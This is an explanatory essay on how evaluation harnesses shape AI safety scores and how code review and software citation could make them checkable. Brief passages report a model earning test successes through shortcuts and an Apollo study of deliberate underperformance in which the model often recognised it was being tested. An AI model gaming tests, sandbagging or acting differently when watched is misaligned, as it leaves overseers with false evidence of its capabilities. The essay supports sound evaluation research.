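# Reviewing and citing the evaluation code behind AI safety results

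## What a safety score depends on besides the model

A safety evaluation is a test that gives evidence of how much harm an AI model could do, or how reliably it refuses to help with harm. Developers publish results when they release a model, and outside groups such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR publish their own. The result is often a percentage, such as the share of simulated break-ins the model completed or of harmful requests it refused. That percentage depends on both the model and the evaluation harness, which is the software that gives the model the test items, carries out the actions it chooses, decides which outcomes count as successes and calculates the average. Changes to the harness alone have moved well-known scores by 15 to 30 points, sometimes more.

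Other sciences have ways to cite, review and re-run the code behind a published result. How much AI safety would gain from them depends on how much the harness affects a score, and which parts of the harness affect it.

### From one test item to a percentage

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Its items pass through nearly every part of a harness. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes 89 tasks in computer terminals, each with its own environment, human-written solution and tests. One is a database task called query-optimize.

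The harness first inserts the task's instruction from the dataset into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every item. The wording at this stage can decide the outcome. In Terminal-Bench's query-optimize task, the tests failed any agent that changed even a single byte of the database file, but the instruction did not mention this condition. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the mismatch in its audit of the benchmark. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, states the condition explicitly.

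Next the harness sends the prompt to the model, usually through an API, the interface by which a program calls a service on the provider's computers. It also sends settings that specify which model to use, how random the output should be, and how much the model should reason before it answers. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, varied the reasoning setting for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's puzzle-game benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum on ARC Prize's standard setup. It scored 35.2% with the setting at "none", so more reasoning effort does not always raise the score.

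Many of the model's replies are commands. One part of the harness, the agent scaffold, runs each command in the test environment, returns the output to the model and repeats the exchange until the model stops or reaches a limit. The evaluator's choice of limit matters a good deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test on simulated computer networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. Small faults in the environment also affect scores. The Chinese developer Z.ai found that one missing software package crashed the agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to Z.ai's figures, which Buchanan and colleagues cite, repairing the environments alone raised Claude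 Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

After the model finishes, the harness has to extract its answer. In a terminal task, the answer is the state of the files the agent leaves behind. In a question-and-answer test, the answer is in the model's text or in the probabilities the model assigns to possible texts, and the extraction rule can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong.

The scorer then determines whether the answer counts as a success, and for Terminal-Bench the scorer is code. The tests for a task called polyglot-c-py had rejected valid solutions, and the average success rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% after maintainers fixed only the tests. Errors can also inflate the success rate. On overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the tests with nothing to compare against, and the success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after maintainers fixed the build.

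Evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, to decide whether a reply gives real help with a harmful request, because this is hard to check with code. The choice of judge is then part of the harness. Buchanan and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much this choice could matter. They had several models apply one rubric to the 89 tasks to find defective ones, and GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini disagreed on 20. Finding defective tasks differs from grading answers, but it requires a similar kind of judgment.

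Finally, a safety score depends on how the harness aggregates the results of individual runs. Some runs crash for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a network failure or a login error. In the Terminal-Bench data, such failures made up roughly 27% of trials, and Buchanan and colleagues excluded them when they analysed why agents fail. Suppose that 27 of 100 runs crash and 44 of the rest succeed. The score is 60% if the harness drops the crashes and 44% if it counts them as failures. The score also depends on how the harness treats repeated attempts. An agent that solves a task half the time scores 50% on average, but has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries.

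### Two meanings of "harness"

People use the word "harness" for two different things. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, uses it to mean the whole test software, as in its lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used framework that runs different models on the same inputs with the same code. According to EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs*, the lab built the framework because papers often lacked the code or detail that others needed to repeat their evaluations. OpenAI's playbook defines a harness more narrowly, as the prompts, tools, memory and retries around the model that let it carry out a task. Buchanan and colleagues also use the narrower sense when they call Codex and Claude Code, two commercial coding agents, harnesses.

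"Agent scaffold" is the clearer name for the inner part, so that "evaluation harness" can refer to the whole. The distinction matters for review because someone who publishes "the harness" in OpenAI's sense may not have published the scorer or the rule for handling crashed runs.

The other framework common in safety work is Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute. It provides datasets, agent scaffolds, isolated environments and scorers that evaluators can combine. METR moved its evaluations to Inspect from an older framework, Vivaria. OpenAI notes that METR reported the switch and re-evaluated models under the new setup.

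### Three cases

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is among the simplest benchmarks, with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran using lm-evaluation-harness, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in its own paper. Hugging Face then tested a set of models on the same questions with three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that made the benchmark, Stanford's HELM framework, and lm-evaluation-harness. The scores below are a selection from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

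| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower under the third program and no longer led Falcon 40B. GPT-NeoX scored near the 25% expected from guessing under the other two programs, and seven points higher under the third.

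The prompts differed only slightly, such as in a line naming the subject or the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differed more in how they read the answer. The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM used the text the model would produce. In Hugging Face's example, a model ranks the correct letter above the other three but would have written "Zygote", so it gets the point under the first rule but not the second. The third program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and wording. Hugging Face did not test prompt and extraction separately, so their effects can't be separated using the table, but the close agreement between the first two columns suggests that the whole-answer rule was responsible. A bug may also have contributed. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Issue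 with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that a later version of the code fixed an error in how it split text into tokens and raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points.

The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rescoring its whole leaderboard. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) announced a leaderboard that used standardized prompts and let readers inspect every raw prompt and prediction.

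That dispute was over multiple-choice questions. For agents, the scaffold adds much more software, and the gaps between scores can be wider. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the same model scores 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard harness. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other setup, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long.

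OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this point some months before. It describes how the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and the history condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra support the finding. Those runs also show that two parts of the harness interact, because reasoning effort greatly changed the standard score but hardly mattered with the adapter, where every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

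Both figures are valid. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and uses the adapter to find out what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. But comparing scores across the two setups can mislead. ARC Prize's results list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, which is still a very large advance. The order of the leading models can also depend on the setup. The same list puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 97.72%, whereas Faisal puts Fable ahead on the standard harness, with 81.2%.

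The Terminal-Bench study comes closest to explaining a gap of this kind. Besides repairing 28 of the 89 tasks, Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI models under both OpenAI's own agent scaffold, Codex, and the benchmark's common baseline, Terminus-2. *Benchmarks as Software*, an earlier conference abstract of the study by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that the largest drop from Codex to Terminus-2 was 29.9 points. The full paper reports gaps of about 30 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 20 for GPT-5.4. When the researchers raised the time limits to 32 times their normal length, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

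They conclude that Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower, not less able. This seems right for these models, although cost limited the longer runs to a subset of agents. Normal limits run from 600 to 12,000 seconds per task, according to *A^2E* (2026), a paper on a tool for auditing agents, so the longest extended limit exceeded four days. The original gap is still real for anyone who wants to know what a model can do in an afternoon.

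Some scaffold effects are smaller. On Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with Codex and 78.2% with Terminus-2, and the benchmark's makers found that the scaffold matters less than the model on average. The task repairs shifted individual scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Rankings may therefore stay stable even when the harness has substantial problems. But stable rankings are of limited help in safety work, where the question is often whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold.

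### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Someone who doubts a score can repeat the work at three depths. One is re-scoring, which means running scoring code again on stored model outputs without calling the model. It takes little compute and shows whether the reported number follows from the outputs and how much it depends on the scoring rule. METR did something close to this by hand for GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time, and its first figure was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the figure fell to about 6 hours after reviewers examined the same runs and stopped counting successes that the model had obtained through shortcuts in the tests.

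Evaluation results can be re-scored only if the evaluators saved the data that the new scoring method requires. Someone with only a file of letter answers from HELM could not compute the lm-evaluation-harness score, which requires the probabilities of whole answers. Similarly, a transcript is not enough to re-score a Terminal-Bench run, because the tests inspect the files rather than the conversation.

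A re-run calls the model again with the same harness and settings. It shows how much the score varies by chance and whether the stated code and settings produce the reported result. For a model behind an API, a difference may also mean that the provider has changed the model. But a re-run repeats any fault in the harness. Anyone who re-ran the January 2023 code on LLaMA 65B would have got 48.8% again, or very nearly, and might have taken that as confirmation of the score.

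Reimplementation means writing the evaluation anew from its published description and comparing the results. Agreement is good evidence that the description is complete and that the score does not depend on a quirk of one program. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since either version may contain an error or the description may not specify enough. The MMLU episode was close to a three-way reimplementation test, and Hugging Face could explain the differences only by reading the programs side by side.

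### Correct code and a valid test

Each of these cases raises two questions: does the code do what the paper says, and does the test measure what the claim is about, whether that is capability, safeguards or which of two models is better? The two questions need different kinds of evidence.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show the difference between the two. Even if both harnesses work exactly as ARC Prize documents them, the 70.3% score is little evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would do in a product that retains its reasoning. OpenAI's playbook has a harder example, in which the research group Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against none in the comparison condition. No bug is involved,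 but it is unclear how well a model's behaviour in a test it recognises predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

Code review bears mainly on the first question. It also helps with the second, because a reviewer who reads that the harness discards reasoning after each move, or stops the agent after ten minutes, learns something about what the score can mean. Buchanan and colleagues' test of their audit method shows how far such reading goes. AI agents examined 34 tasks drawn from other benchmarks and ran each task's reference solution. The method flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 were defective. The reviewers also found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer in LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and a question from Humanity's Last Exam with two plausible correct answers. Scoring code can work correctly with a wrong answer key, so noticing the LAB-Bench error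 takes someone who knows the biology.

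## How other sciences review research code, and whether an evaluation harness would qualify

Scientists review research code in two main ways. Some journals and communities review software that many researchers will use, such as a statistics package. Others check whether the scripts behind a single paper produce the numbers in it. An evaluation harness often fits both categories. For example, lm-evaluation-harness is a shared tool with many users, but the prompt template and scoring rule for one benchmark, and the settings of one run, belong to a particular result, which a review of the shared tool does not check.

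### Review of software that others will use

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software, which give the developers academic credit and other researchers something to cite. Most of the review concerns the software, not the paper. Under JOSS's *Review criteria*, volunteer reviewers install the software and check that its main functions work. They also read the documentation, look for tests and confirm that the code has a recognised open-source licence. JOSS prefers an automated test suite but accepts a documented manual check, such as a sample input with a known output. It does not reject a submission outright for needing major revisions, and authors can take as long as they need to make them.

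JOSS rejects tools written for a single analysis, and its review does not cover what other people later compute with the software. It requires that reviewers be able to reproduce any original results in a submission. The version of lm-evaluation-harness that gave LLaMA 65B a score 15 points lower than two other programs did would probably have passed, because it installed and ran, and comparing the probabilities of whole answers was a defensible design.

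rOpenSci, a community of scientists who build and curate software in the programming language R, reads the code more closely. Editors first run automated tests on a submitted package and then assign two independent reviewers, who comment on the quality and usability of the code as well as its documentation. Authors and reviewers discuss the package under their own names in a public thread, where replies take minutes to days. Once the reviewers approve the changes, the package receives a badge and joins rOpenSci's collection. pyOpenSci runs a similar review for Python packages, and Python is the language of both lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect.

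rOpenSci's editors sometimes pair a reviewer who knows a package's programming methods with one who knows its scientific field. Safety evaluations need the same pairing, as the wrong reference answer in LAB-Bench shows.

### New rules for AI-written code

Reviewers used to assume that a large body of code took a lot of human work. JOSS asked for roughly three months of developer time as a sign of scholarly effort. Smith explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that the journal dropped this test because code that once took three months can sometimes take three days, or even three hours, with AI tools.

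Under the 2026 rules, JOSS looks instead for evidence that researchers use the software or soon will, that its authors made real design decisions, and that they developed it in the open over time. A project developed in private needs at least six months of public history before submission, with releases and public discussion of problems or proposed changes. Reviewers check this early, and if the authors made the code public only days before submitting, the reviewer alerts the editor, who can reject the paper without a full review. A project with a single author also needs some sign of outside use or involvement.

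JOSS still accepts AI-written code, but all authors must state whether they used AI tools. Those who did must name the tools and versions, say where they used them, and confirm that people checked the output and made the main design decisions. Reviewers may use AI for minor tasks such as checking grammar, but must make the judgements themselves.

rOpenSci did not change which packages it accepts, because its authors often want feedback on software at an early stage. It asks authors who used AI tools to describe how, and to affirm that they have carefully reviewed everything the tools generated. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* gives the example of authors who are not proficient in the language C and had a model write most of their C code, which might lead reviewers to look harder at the tests for that part. The editors' main worry is that volunteers could end up thinking more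 about a package's design than its authors did. According to rOpenSci, pyOpenSci has adopted similar rules.

The six-month rule suits JOSS's purpose of rewarding lasting contributions to research software, but it is a poor guide to whether a safety score is right. A harness that a laboratory has tested internally for years would fail on the day of its release, while one with a faulty answer key could pass after six months in public. Disclosure of which code a model wrote is more useful to someone reviewing an evaluation. If a model wrote both the scorer and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so the reviewer has a reason to work through some cases by hand.

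### Checks on the code behind one paper

CODECHECK is a volunteer scheme for running the code behind a paper, often during peer review. Nüst and Eglen (2021) describe the usual procedure in *CODECHECK*. The author sends the journal the code, the data and instructions for running them, and the journal finds a "codechecker". If something breaks, the codechecker reports the problem to the author rather than repairing the code, then tries again once the author has corrected it. The codechecker then writes a certificate listing the figures, tables or numbers they regenerated, and normally deposits it with the code and data in a public archive.

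Nüst and Eglen distinguish verification, checking whether the code generates the output its authors report, from validation, checking whether it uses the right method for the research question. CODECHECK covers only verification, and its minimum standard is low. In a later talk, *CODECHECK*, Eglen and Nüst (2026) say the question is whether the code was "reproducible once for someone else". They check that it produces the expected number of output files and leave the contents for others to inspect. *CODECHECK*, from 4TU.ResearchData, a service for Dutch technical universities, describes a stronger test, in which the code must produce the paper's reported results before the software record gets a "Code Works" badge. Because these tests differ, readers have to open the certificate to find out what the codechecker compared.

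Re-scoring would fit this scheme well. The stored model outputs would be the data, and the scorer and aggregation rules would be the code. If the scorer is ordinary code, the codechecker would not need access to any model, and the check could take an afternoon. The check would also reveal choices such as how crashed runs were treated.

Economics journals go further, because their own staff do the checking and publication depends on it. Under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, revised in February 2026, authors must supply their data and code before the journal accepts the paper, and the association's data editor runs reproducibility checks. Authors must include every program that turns the raw data into the published results. If they cannot release the data, they must normally still publish the code. They must also state how long the programs take to run,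 which program produces which table, and how much money and time another researcher would need to obtain the data.

The policy also covers experiments and surveys, for which authors must supply the questionnaires and the instructions that participants received. The prompts are the closest equivalent in an AI evaluation, so a paper that described its prompts without printing them would be incomplete by this standard.

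Students do most of the checking. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, Lars Vilhuber, the data editor, runs a laboratory that handles about 400 articles a year, and 201 undergraduates, mostly from Cornell University, have worked there after about 20 hours of training. That is enough training to follow instructions, run programs and compare a table with the published one. The journal's referees still judge whether the statistical model suits the economic question.

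Computer science conferences use badges. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, defines several, and a committee at each participating conference awards them after reviewing a study's "artifacts". ETAPS, a group of software conferences, explains that artifacts include both the objects authors made for the study and those the study generated. An evaluation's stored outputs would count as well as its code.

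The badges certify very different things:

- *Artifacts Available* means that the authors have placed the material in a public archive. secartifacts, a site about artifact review at security conferences, notes that this badge requires nothing about whether the code works.
- *Artifacts Evaluated* comes in two levels. For the "Functional" level, reviewers have to find the material documented, complete and possible to run. "Reusable" sets a higher standard of quality. Authors need not publish the material, according to the compiler conference CC 2022, but the reviewers must have access to it.
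- *Results Reproduced* means that other people obtained the main results with the help of the authors' own artifacts. sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide for systems conferences, allows a tolerance, so the new results need only be consistent with the paper's main claims.
- *Results Replicated* means that another team obtained the results with artifacts it had developed independently.

For an evaluation, "Reproduced" corresponds to a re-run and "Replicated" to a reimplementation. The ACM used to define these two words the other way round. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced the swap, so an older "Replicated" badge means what "Reproduced" means now.

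Journals differ just as much. *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (2026), by a group of journal reproducibility editors, compares selected journals' policies, finds large differences in what they require, and proposes a shared system with several tiers. Until such a system exists, "the journal reviewed the code" could mean that someone reran the whole analysis or only checked that a link opened.

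### How much the checks achieve

Published code often fails to run when nobody has checked it. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, downloaded 2,109 replication packages from the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. The packages contained 9,078 files of R code, and the researchers ran them automatically in three versions of R. A file counted as a success if it finished without an error in any version. Only 25% did. After a program had repaired common faults, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, the figure was 40%. It was 56% when the researchers combined the results of both attempts. (The paper's abstract instead gives 56% as the share that failed after the repairs, which does not match its results table.)

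These percentages exclude files that ran out of time, which were about half of those with a recorded result. The method probably also made the code look worse than it was. The researchers could not tell what order to run a package's files in, and R installed the newest version of each library by default, even if the author had used an older one. But many readers would run into the same problems.

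A file that runs can still give the wrong numbers. Trisovic and colleagues compared the new output with the original in only three packages, chosen at random from those in which every file had run. The numbers mostly agreed, with small differences in one package, and some plots did not appear. Three packages are too few to show how often code that runs also gives the published result.

CODECHECK's results look far better. Nüst and Eglen report 25 reproductions: ten in neuroscience, nine in geographic information science, five of COVID-19 models and one in machine learning. In the 2026 talk, Eglen says he has yet to fail in a reproduction. But this record doesn't show how often ordinary papers can be reproduced. Six of the 25 checks were demonstrations, three of them on code that project members had written for the purpose. At least two others used only part of the data. Nüst and Eglen also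 chose many of the papers themselves, and authors who expected to fail had little reason to take part.

Contact with the author probably explains some of the difference too. Eglen and Nüst's list of common errors includes fixed file paths, missing libraries and missing instructions, which are much like the faults that kept the Dataverse code from running. An automated study records these as failures, whereas a codechecker emails the author, who corrects them. Nüst and Eglen found that a check generally took two to five hours of work, excluding computing time, which was about 17 hours for one model of COVID-19 in the United States.

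One of the 25 checks covered the Imperial College model that in March 2020 predicted the effects of lockdown measures in the UK. The codechecker reproduced the results, which answered doubts about whether the code could produce them but did not settle whether the model's assumptions about the epidemic were right. A certificate for a dangerous-capability score would likewise confirm that the code could produce the score, but not that the assumptions behind the evaluation were right.

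Many economics packages seem to need work even when authors know that someone will check them. The AEA Data Editor counted 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, or about 1.6 each, and every report is a round of checking with notes on what to improve. Trisovic and colleagues also found that the three political science journals with the strictest policies had the highest share of code that ran, while journal collections as a whole did little better than the archive's average, at 42% against 40%. The policies may not explain all of the difference, since strict journals may attract more careful authors.

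Demanding materials can also have an effect before anyone runs them. Nüst and Eglen recount that Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, a journal editor, asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts before sending them to reviewers, and researchers withdrew 21 of them.

All these figures concern whether code runs. There is less evidence on whether review finds errors in code that runs but gives a wrong answer, which is the greater danger for a safety score. *Developers Perception of Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (Eisty and Carver, 2021) collected 84 responses from interviews and a survey, and found that research teams reviewed much of their code but lacked a formal process and enough reviewers. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (Malik, Carver and Eisty, 2025) put similar questions to 61 research software engineers, of whom 41% strongly agreed and 44% somewhat agreed that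 review reduces bugs. These are opinions from people who answered a notice in research-software newsletters and chat groups, so they are probably skewed in favour of review. Eisty and Carver also cite earlier studies of other software, in which about 75% of the changes made after review improved code quality or documentation and only 25% affected what the program did.

The Translational Neuromodeling Unit in Zurich made code review compulsory in 2019. *Structured Code Review in Mental Health Research* (2025) describes the procedure. Another scientist reproduces the results on a different machine, checks the analysis for errors and writes a short report. In machine-learning projects, the review must happen before anyone opens the data held back for the final test. Reviewers in the unit have found analyses that loaded the wrong files, miscalculated a test statistic, or shifted rows of data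 so that participants were matched with other people's measurements. A program with errors like these can still finish normally and print a believable number, so checking only that it runs would miss them. The unit does not report how many reviews it did or how many errors the reviews missed. One error, an unintended default setting in outside software, was found only after publication and led to a formal correction.

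*Testing Computational Reproducibility Review in Editorial Workflows of Academic Journals*, by Caquelin, Heyard and colleagues, describes a randomized trial that could show what a reproducibility check adds to ordinary peer review. The trial began in January 2025 as part of iRISE, a European project on reproducibility. It randomly assigns manuscripts to standard peer review, either alone or with an added step in which researchers try to reproduce the main statistical results and send the authors their findings. After publication, the team tests the papers in both groups and compares how many it can reproduce.

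The team planned to include 200 manuscripts by September 2026. By April 2025 it had found 17 eligible ones at its first partner journal, *GigaScience*, a pace that would have yielded about 90 by the end. The project schedule in CAMARADES's *Deliverable Management and Quality Assurance* lists a report on the results for February 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. *Use of an Open Science Checklist and Reproducibility of Findings*, by Dewi, Rethlefsen and colleagues, describes another randomized trial, of a checklist at *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open*. For now, the case that review catches wrong results rests on opinion and good examples.

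### Conference rules for evaluation papers

Researchers who build AI evaluations often publish at machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has a separate track for such work, which it renamed "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026. In the track's call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) requires code at submission if the main contribution is something reusable that runs, such as a benchmark suite, test environment or software tool. Reviewers must be able to get the code without asking the authors, who must make it public before the final version is due. A paper that mainly offers analysis or a new method can appear without code if the text gives enough detail to assess its claims.

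NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines tell reviewers to verify that the code is accessible, documented and possible to run. Authors who submit none have to explain why, and reviewers judge the explanation. For an evaluation tool, the guidelines recommend rejection if there is neither code nor a convincing reason for leaving it out. For benchmark papers, they say only that code is "strongly encouraged", but the call for papers lists benchmark suites among the things that require it. An author with a new benchmark would be wise to submit the code.

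Reviewers also consider whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper. They are judging the description, which is a much weaker check than a "Results Reproduced" badge, where someone has to obtain the results. NeurIPS also differs from JOSS in its rules on AI. It does not ask authors in this track to disclose basic coding assistance, and it forbids reviewers to use language models at all.

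Private test items are a partial exception. According to NeurIPS's 2026 FAQ, a paper may describe test items withheld so that models cannot train on them, but its main contribution must be the part that the authors release. None of these rules apply to scores that a developer publishes only in its own report on a new model.

### An open harness and an internal one

Two examples show what the schemes would mean for AI safety. The first is lm-evaluation-harness, which has public code and has users and contributors outside EleutherAI. The second is a hypothetical but typical private harness, with its own prompts, agent scaffold and judge model, that a developer used to measure the refusal rate in a report on a new model.

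| Scheme | lm-evaluation-harness | Private harness |
|---|---|---|
| JOSS | Fits the criteria; reviewers see all the code | Ineligible until it has an open licence and six months of public history |
| rOpenSci and pyOpenSci | Wrong language for rOpenSci; pyOpenSci is the closer fit | Ineligible, because the review takes place in public |
| CODECHECK | Suits one result produced with the harness, not the harness as a whole | Eligible only if the developer releases the code and data, apart from sensitive material |
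| Data editor, as in economics | Would check one result, with its prompts and settings | Code and prompts would normally have to be public, even if some data stayed private |
| ACM badges | Could earn any of them through a paper at a participating conference | Could earn "Functional" or "Reusable" if reviewers get access, but not "Available" |
| NeurIPS evaluation track | Code required for a paper that presents the harness | A paper that presents it needs code; an analysis of its results might not |

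The open harness would qualify under nearly every scheme, but each would cover a different part of it. A JOSS reviewer could read any file but would mainly test whether the framework installs and works. lm-evaluation-harness contains code for very many benchmarks, and nobody could compare each one with its original paper in a single review. The MMLU problem was in the code for one benchmark, and the faults in Terminal-Bench were also mostly in individual tasks, including their tests and environments. So the parts specific to one result need the closest reading, and a review of reusable software is least likely to reach them.

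A CODECHECK certificate would have had a different weakness, because the codechecker would have re-run the January 2023 version of the harness on LLaMA 65B and correctly certified that it produced 48.8%. An independent team seeking a "Results Replicated" badge would have been more likely to find the problem, because it would have written its own scorer and might well have got a number nearer 64%.

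The ACM's "Functional" and "Reusable" badges are the most promising example to follow for the private harness, because reviewers can examine material that the public never sees. They could read the prompts, trace a refusal from the model's reply to the judge model's verdict, and run the whole program on a few items. Other fields also have ways to check restricted data in confidence. But the badges are for papers at participating conferences, so someone would have to set up an equivalent for developers' reports on new models.

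Many private harnesses also have a public part. A laboratory that builds its tests on Inspect could rely on outside review of the framework and ask for a confidential check of only its own prompts, scaffold and scorer. The reviewer would have less work and could concentrate on the code that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

### Whether reviewers can keep pace

One objection is that volunteers cannot do all this before the results go out of date. NeurIPS took papers for the 2026 track until 6 May and announced its decisions 20 weeks later, on 24 September. OpenAI's score on ARC Prize's standard harness rose by about 55 points between GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A privately developed harness would wait even longer at JOSS, which requires six months of public history before review begins. Volunteers are also scarce, and rOpenSci's worry about AI-written packages applies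 even more to evaluations, because AI makes it easier to write a new harness but not much easier to understand one.

This seems right about full peer review of individual scores, but a harness usually outlasts the models it tests. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench, and repairs to its tasks benefit everyone who uses the benchmark afterwards. A reviewer who has read a harness once can later read only the changes. Software teams already work this way. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, 71% of the engineers said they typically review changes of up to about 100 lines, and most got a final decision on their own code within a week.

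When a new model runs on an already-reviewed harness, a reviewer only has to read the changes and re-score the stored outputs. CODECHECK's two to five hours is a reasonable guess for how long this takes on a simple question-and-answer test. It is probably too low for an agent evaluation whose scaffold the developer has rebuilt for the new model, because most of the code that matters is then new.

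Economists dealt with the shortage of volunteers by paying people. Developers that can afford to run large evaluations can afford a few days of checking, and mechanical checks do not require rare expertise, as the undergraduates at Cornell show. But it matters who employs the checkers. The American Economic Association pays for its checks from its own budget, so authors do not choose or pay the people who examine their work. Its data editor expects cuts to that funding in the coming years.

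Laboratories can also do some of the review themselves before outsiders are involved. The Zurich unit's reviewers are colleagues from the same group, so a project does not have to wait for a journal, and the review comes before the final test. A developer could likewise require colleagues to review its harness before running it on a new model. Colleagues are less independent than outsiders and may share assumptions, but they could still catch a misaligned row or a wrong default setting before the score is public. Outside reviewers who finish after the next model is released can still correct the harness before it is used to test the following one.

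## Citing the exact version of a harness

To review only what has changed in a harness, a reviewer needs to know which version the last reviewer saw and which version produced the new score. Researchers normally record this in a citation. A software citation credits the people who wrote the program and helps readers find it. It should also specify the exact version, so that readers can get the same code the author ran.

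Many authors cite only the paper that introduced a benchmark or harness. This gives credit and may help readers find the code, but it doesn't identify the version, because developers keep changing the code after the paper comes out. The three programs in the MMLU dispute all ran a benchmark from the same paper, so citing that paper would not have shown which code produced LLaMA 65B's score of 63.6% and which produced its 48.8%.

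### How often papers give the version

Howison and Bullard found 286 mentions of software in 90 biology articles. *Software Citation Principles* (Smith, Katz and Niemeyer, 2016) reprints their breakdown: 37% of the mentions cited a publication, and 31% gave only the software's name in the text. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) reports from the same study that only 28% of mentions included any version information. A version number is of little use if nobody has kept that version, and a reader could recover the specific version in just 5% of mentions.

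The figures are somewhat better in a larger sample. *SoMeSci* (2021) covers 3,123 mentions of software in scientific articles, of which 39% gave a version, 16% a formal citation and 4% a web address. It also includes 170 statements in which authors said where they had deposited software. Of these, 96% gave a web address but only 3% gave a version. People who publish an evaluation are in a similar position, and a repository link without a version leads to whatever code is there when the reader clicks.

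Formal citations often share the weakness of the MMLU example. In a 2023 study by Schindler and colleagues, also described in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, 69.6% of formal software citations pointed to an article about the software, which can't identify the code. These studies don't cover AI evaluations, where the rate could differ. But *The software space of science* (2026) finds that researchers still have no common practice for citing a repository or a particular version of it, and still default to web addresses.

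### Six principles, applied to a safety evaluation

The most widely used guidance is the set of software citation principles from FORCE11, a group that works on how researchers communicate their results. Smith, Katz and Niemeyer wrote them with a working group of about 50 people. The table applies the principles to MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. MASK's evaluation code is in Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks that run on the Inspect framework.

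| Principle | What it asks for | How the MASK evaluation does |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Authors put software in the reference list, on the same basis as papers | Any author can do this |
| Credit and attribution | The citation credits all contributors | Different people wrote the benchmark, the Inspect version and the framework, so one entry can't credit them all |
| Unique identification | A machine can read the identifier, and nothing else shares it | The name "MASK" fails, because at least two programs run the benchmark |
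| Persistence | The identifier and description outlast the software | A repository's web address fails, because the owner can delete or move it |
| Accessibility | The citation helps readers get the software and what they need to use it | The code is open, but readers must request access to the dataset |
| Specificity | The citation identifies the version used | The paper fails, and so does the address of the repository |

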